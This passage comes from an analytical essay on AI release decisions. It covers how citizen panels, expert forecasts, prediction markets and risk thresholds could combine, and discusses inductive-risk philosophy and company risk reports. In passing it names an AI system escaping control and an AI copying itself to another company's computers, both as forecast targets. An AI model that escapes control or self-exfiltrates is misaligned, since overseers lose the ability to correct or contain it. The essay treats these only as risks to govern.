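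Regulators in other industries do publish numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would reach that limit if its probability were 1 in 10,000 per year. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' final estimate of 3% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 2,600 per year, which is above the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% works out at about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is below it. The limit may be too lax for this risk, because it was designed for individual deaths and many people think that losing everyone at once is worse than the sum of the deaths.

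Consent matters too. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr (1969) estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. His method was crude because he assumed that people were content with the risks they already faced, but it is plausible that people accept more risk when they choose it. A frontier model can impose risks on people who have never used one.

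Panels may not give stable answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed people the odds of some unlikely events, their estimates of extinction risk fell about 600,000-fold. If a briefing uses "50 times" as its example, panels may well settle near 50. The organisers could test for this by giving different groups different examples. If the groups' thresholds differ a lot, they mostly reflect the briefing.

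### When the forecasters' disagreement matters

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were estimates of the risk from releasing one model. What follows depends on the panel:

| How bad the harm is, as a multiple of the benefit | Threshold | Decision at 0.38% | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Release | Release |
| 50 | 2% | Release | Hold back |
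| 200 | 0.5% | Release | Hold back |
| 300 | 0.33% | Hold back | Hold back |

If the panel sets its threshold between about 33 and 263, the decision depends on how the dispute is resolved. At a threshold outside that range, such as 20 or 300, the decision is the same either way. The panel should therefore set its threshold first, because nobody can tell whether better forecasts are worth paying for until it does.

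If the dispute matters, the panel has to decide how much to trust each group. At 50 times, the weighted average of the two forecasts reaches the 2% threshold when the experts get about 62% of the weight. So the members only have to decide whether they trust the experts considerably more than the superforecasters. That is still hard, because the two groups scored about the same on other questions.

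The method of combining the forecasts can also change the decision. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which is 1.07%. For a panel that says 80 times, with a threshold of 1.25%, the ordinary average means holding the model back and the geometric mean means releasing it. Hardly any citizens would notice this choice in a technical appendix, so the organisers should at least show the result under both methods.

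### Renn's sequence of stakeholders, experts and citizens

The oldest of three designs that would separate forecasts from value judgments comes from the sociologist Ortwin Renn, whose ideas the British waste committee borrowed for its second assessment. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, describe three steps. First, interest groups list their criteria for judging the options. Experts then estimate how each option would perform on each criterion, and discuss their disagreements in small groups to find out which ones are real. Finally, randomly selected citizens study these estimates, weigh the criteria and recommend an option. The paper describes applications to energy policy in West Germany and sewage sludge in New Jersey.

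For a frontier model, the interest groups might be AI companies, hospitals, trade unions and safety campaigners. An advantage of the design is that nobody has to be good at everything. Campaigners, for example, can say what they fear without having to estimate how likely it is.

The interest groups can manipulate the result through the list of criteria. Suppose the list has four criteria, one of them "economic benefit", and citizens weight them about equally, so economic benefit gets 25%. If the companies persuade the organisers to split it into new jobs, new firms and cheaper services, three of the six criteria are now economic, and their combined weight may rise towards 50%. Decision researchers have found that people give more total weight to a criterion once it is split up. The organisers can also influence the result through their choice of experts, as the British committee discovered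 when few scientists from environmental groups came to its safety workshop.

Renn's design does little for forecasts of harms that nobody can score afterwards. The small-group discussions force experts to explain why they disagree about, say, an AI system escaping control. But the citizens still have only the experts' credentials as a reason to trust the estimates, with no record of past accuracy. And if the experts end up agreeing on a single figure, the citizens won't learn that they had disagreed.

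### Hanson's votes and bets

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that betting markets, rather than experts, forecast which policies would raise it. Each proposal has two markets, where speculators trade an asset that pays out according to future welfare. The organisers cancel all trades in the first market if the government rejects the proposal, and all trades in the second if the government adopts it. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the government adopts the proposal.

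Traders who forecast badly lose money, so the system rewards accuracy without anyone having to decide who is an expert. An AI company could still try to influence the decision by pushing up the price of the "release" asset. Hanson argues that this would give other traders an easy profit. In a laboratory market he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders with an incentive to manipulate the price did not make it less accurate. That finding is more reassuring for small markets with known stakes than for a market where a release is worth billions to one trader and the others have only modest savings to bet. The politicians who write the welfare measure also influence the decision, because anything they leave out of the measure is not counted.

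The two prices can also fail to show whether releasing a model today would raise welfare. Suppose traders expect the government to release the model only if secret safety tests go well. The "release" asset will then trade high because it pays only if the tests went well.

The design fails when a decision could cause extinction. Suppose welfare would be 64 if the company releases the model and all goes well, 0 if everyone dies, and 63 if the company holds the model back. If the chance of extinction after a release is 3%, the expected welfare from releasing is 0.97 × 64, or about 62, so holding back is better. But a trader who sells the "release" asset because he expects everyone to die can't collect his profit if he is right. Traders therefore have no financial reason to price in extinction. The market prices are then 64 for releasing and 63 for holding back, so the government allows the release.

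Hanson could instead let people bet on warning signs, such as whether an AI system will copy itself to another company's computers by a certain date. These bets would help with near-term forecasts, but someone would still have to decide how much each warning sign raises the risk of extinction, which no bet can settle.

### A panel that sees the spread

In the third design, a citizen panel chooses the questions, receives a spread of forecasts and sets the threshold. Nobody seems to have tried all of this together on AI, but most of the parts exist.

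The citizens would first say what they want to know, and professional question writers would turn this into questions with dates and clear conditions. Each member would then privately write down how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit, discuss it with the others, and write it down again. Only after this would the panel see forecasts, with reasons, from groups such as specialists, superforecasters and AI systems, none of which had seen the others' numbers. If members saw the forecasts earlier, someone who wanted the model released could pick a risk threshold above them.

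Such a panel would take weeks to assemble, so it couldn't meet before every release. It would have to set its threshold in advance, as the EU Code already requires companies to do, and meet again perhaps once a year. Between meetings, the regulator or the company would apply the threshold and would have to publicly explain any departure from it.

Members could manipulate the threshold by exaggerating. Suppose five of them put the harm at 20, 50, 50, 200 and 10,000 times the benefit. The average is 2,064, which gives a threshold of about 0.05%, so one person has in effect decided for everyone. The median is 50, which keeps the threshold at 2%. However, a sincere answer of 10,000 would have just as little effect on the median as an exaggerated one.

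The larger danger comes from the panel's organisers, who choose the forecasters and write the briefing. The company being judged also has most of the information about its own model. It could withhold a worrying test result, which would lead even honest forecasters to underestimate the risk. Independent evaluators with access to the company would reduce this problem, but selecting citizens by lottery would not.

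For harms where forecasts can't be scored, this design has one advantage over the others in that citizens can see how far apart the forecasts are. They can decide beforehand how to handle the disagreement, for instance by acting on the highest forecast from any group that has performed well on related short-term questions. How cautious to be about uncertainty is largely a value judgment, so it suits a panel. But under the highest-forecast rule, one very worried group could block every release. The tournament also found no link between short-term accuracy and views on extinction, so a good short-term record is a weak reason to trust anyone's forecast of it.

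### Is it possible to keep values out of a forecast?

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether factual judgments can be separated from value judgments. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A scientist who declares the drug safe has therefore made a value judgment.

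In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. He pointed out that the same vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the scientist can't know in advance which mistake matters. If she reports that a batch is 99% likely to be free of live virus, a doctor and a vet can each apply their own standard.

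Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of 2, the company's threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

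"Leaned towards not" is a forecast, but "not crossed" is a decision. Let q be the probability that Anthropic had crossed the line, F the cost of taking precautions unnecessarily, and M the cost of failing to take them when they are needed. Anthropic should act as if it had crossed the line when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means when

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should take precautions once the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 10%. Researchers who put that probability at 30% would honestly lean towards "not crossed", but the company should still take the precautions. Rudner is right that a yes-or-no answer hides a value judgment. Reporting a probability would have exposed it, as Jeffrey rightly says, and a panel could then have chosen the nine-to-one ratio.

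Jeffrey's reply works only if experts give probabilities, and current rules don't require them to. The Code accepts the word "moderate". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades dangers in its headings with phrases such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers have to guess whether "very unlikely" means more or less than 2%, and the specialist who chose the phrase may have been thinking about how much risk is tolerable.

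In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) raises the harder objection that value judgments enter long before anyone states a probability. She describes studies in which researchers fed dioxin to rats and checked their livers for tumours. Different pathologists examined the same slides and counted different numbers of cancers. A pathologist has to decide whether to count a borderline slide as cancer, and it matters whether missing a cancer or reporting one that isn't there is the worse mistake. Whoever later calculates the risk of dioxin starts from the resulting count.

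AI testers often face borderline cases. Suppose they have a model attempt a dangerous laboratory plan 100 times, and 4 attempts clearly succeed while 6 are doubtful. The success rate is 4% under a strict reading and 10% under a generous one, and forecasters who see only the first figure will reach different conclusions from those who see only the second. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists similar choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She argues that nobody holds companies accountable for these choices or makes companies disclose them as choices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that companies use different methods and baselines for biological risks, so outsiders can hardly compare the results.

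Jeffrey's defenders can answer that testers should report both figures and let forecasters account for the uncertainty. For borderline attempts, that would take little effort and work well. It can't work for everything, because testers make thousands of small choices and also choose which dangers to test for. So the division between facts and values is never complete, but it can still be good enough if the testers' values don't change the decision. If the panel's threshold is 2%, for example, honest testers with different values could produce forecasts of 0.1% and 0.3% without affecting the decision, whereas forecasts of 1% and 3% would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

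Scoring should discourage forecasters from letting their values shift their estimates, but it does so only weakly where it matters most, when a small shift can change a decision. A forecaster who believes a risk is 1% but reports 3% to be safe worsens her expected Brier score by the square of the difference, or 0.0004, which is too little for anyone to notice. Yet if the threshold for stopping a release is 2%, her report stops it. Forecasts of extinction will never be scored, so even this small penalty disappears.

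Her caution also gets counted twice. The panel thought it was treating the harm as 50 times the benefit. If every forecaster triples the probability without saying so, the panel is holding back anything with a true forecast above 0.67%, as if the harm were 150 times the benefit. A company's forecasters could instead lower their estimates, also without consequences.

This is a reason to let citizens make some of the choices that testers now make alone, but not to let them make the forecasts, since they have values too and know less about the models. Before testing starts, a panel could decide whether doubtful attempts count as successes and how large the safety margin should be. The forecasters would then know that the panel had already allowed for caution, and could report what they actually believe.
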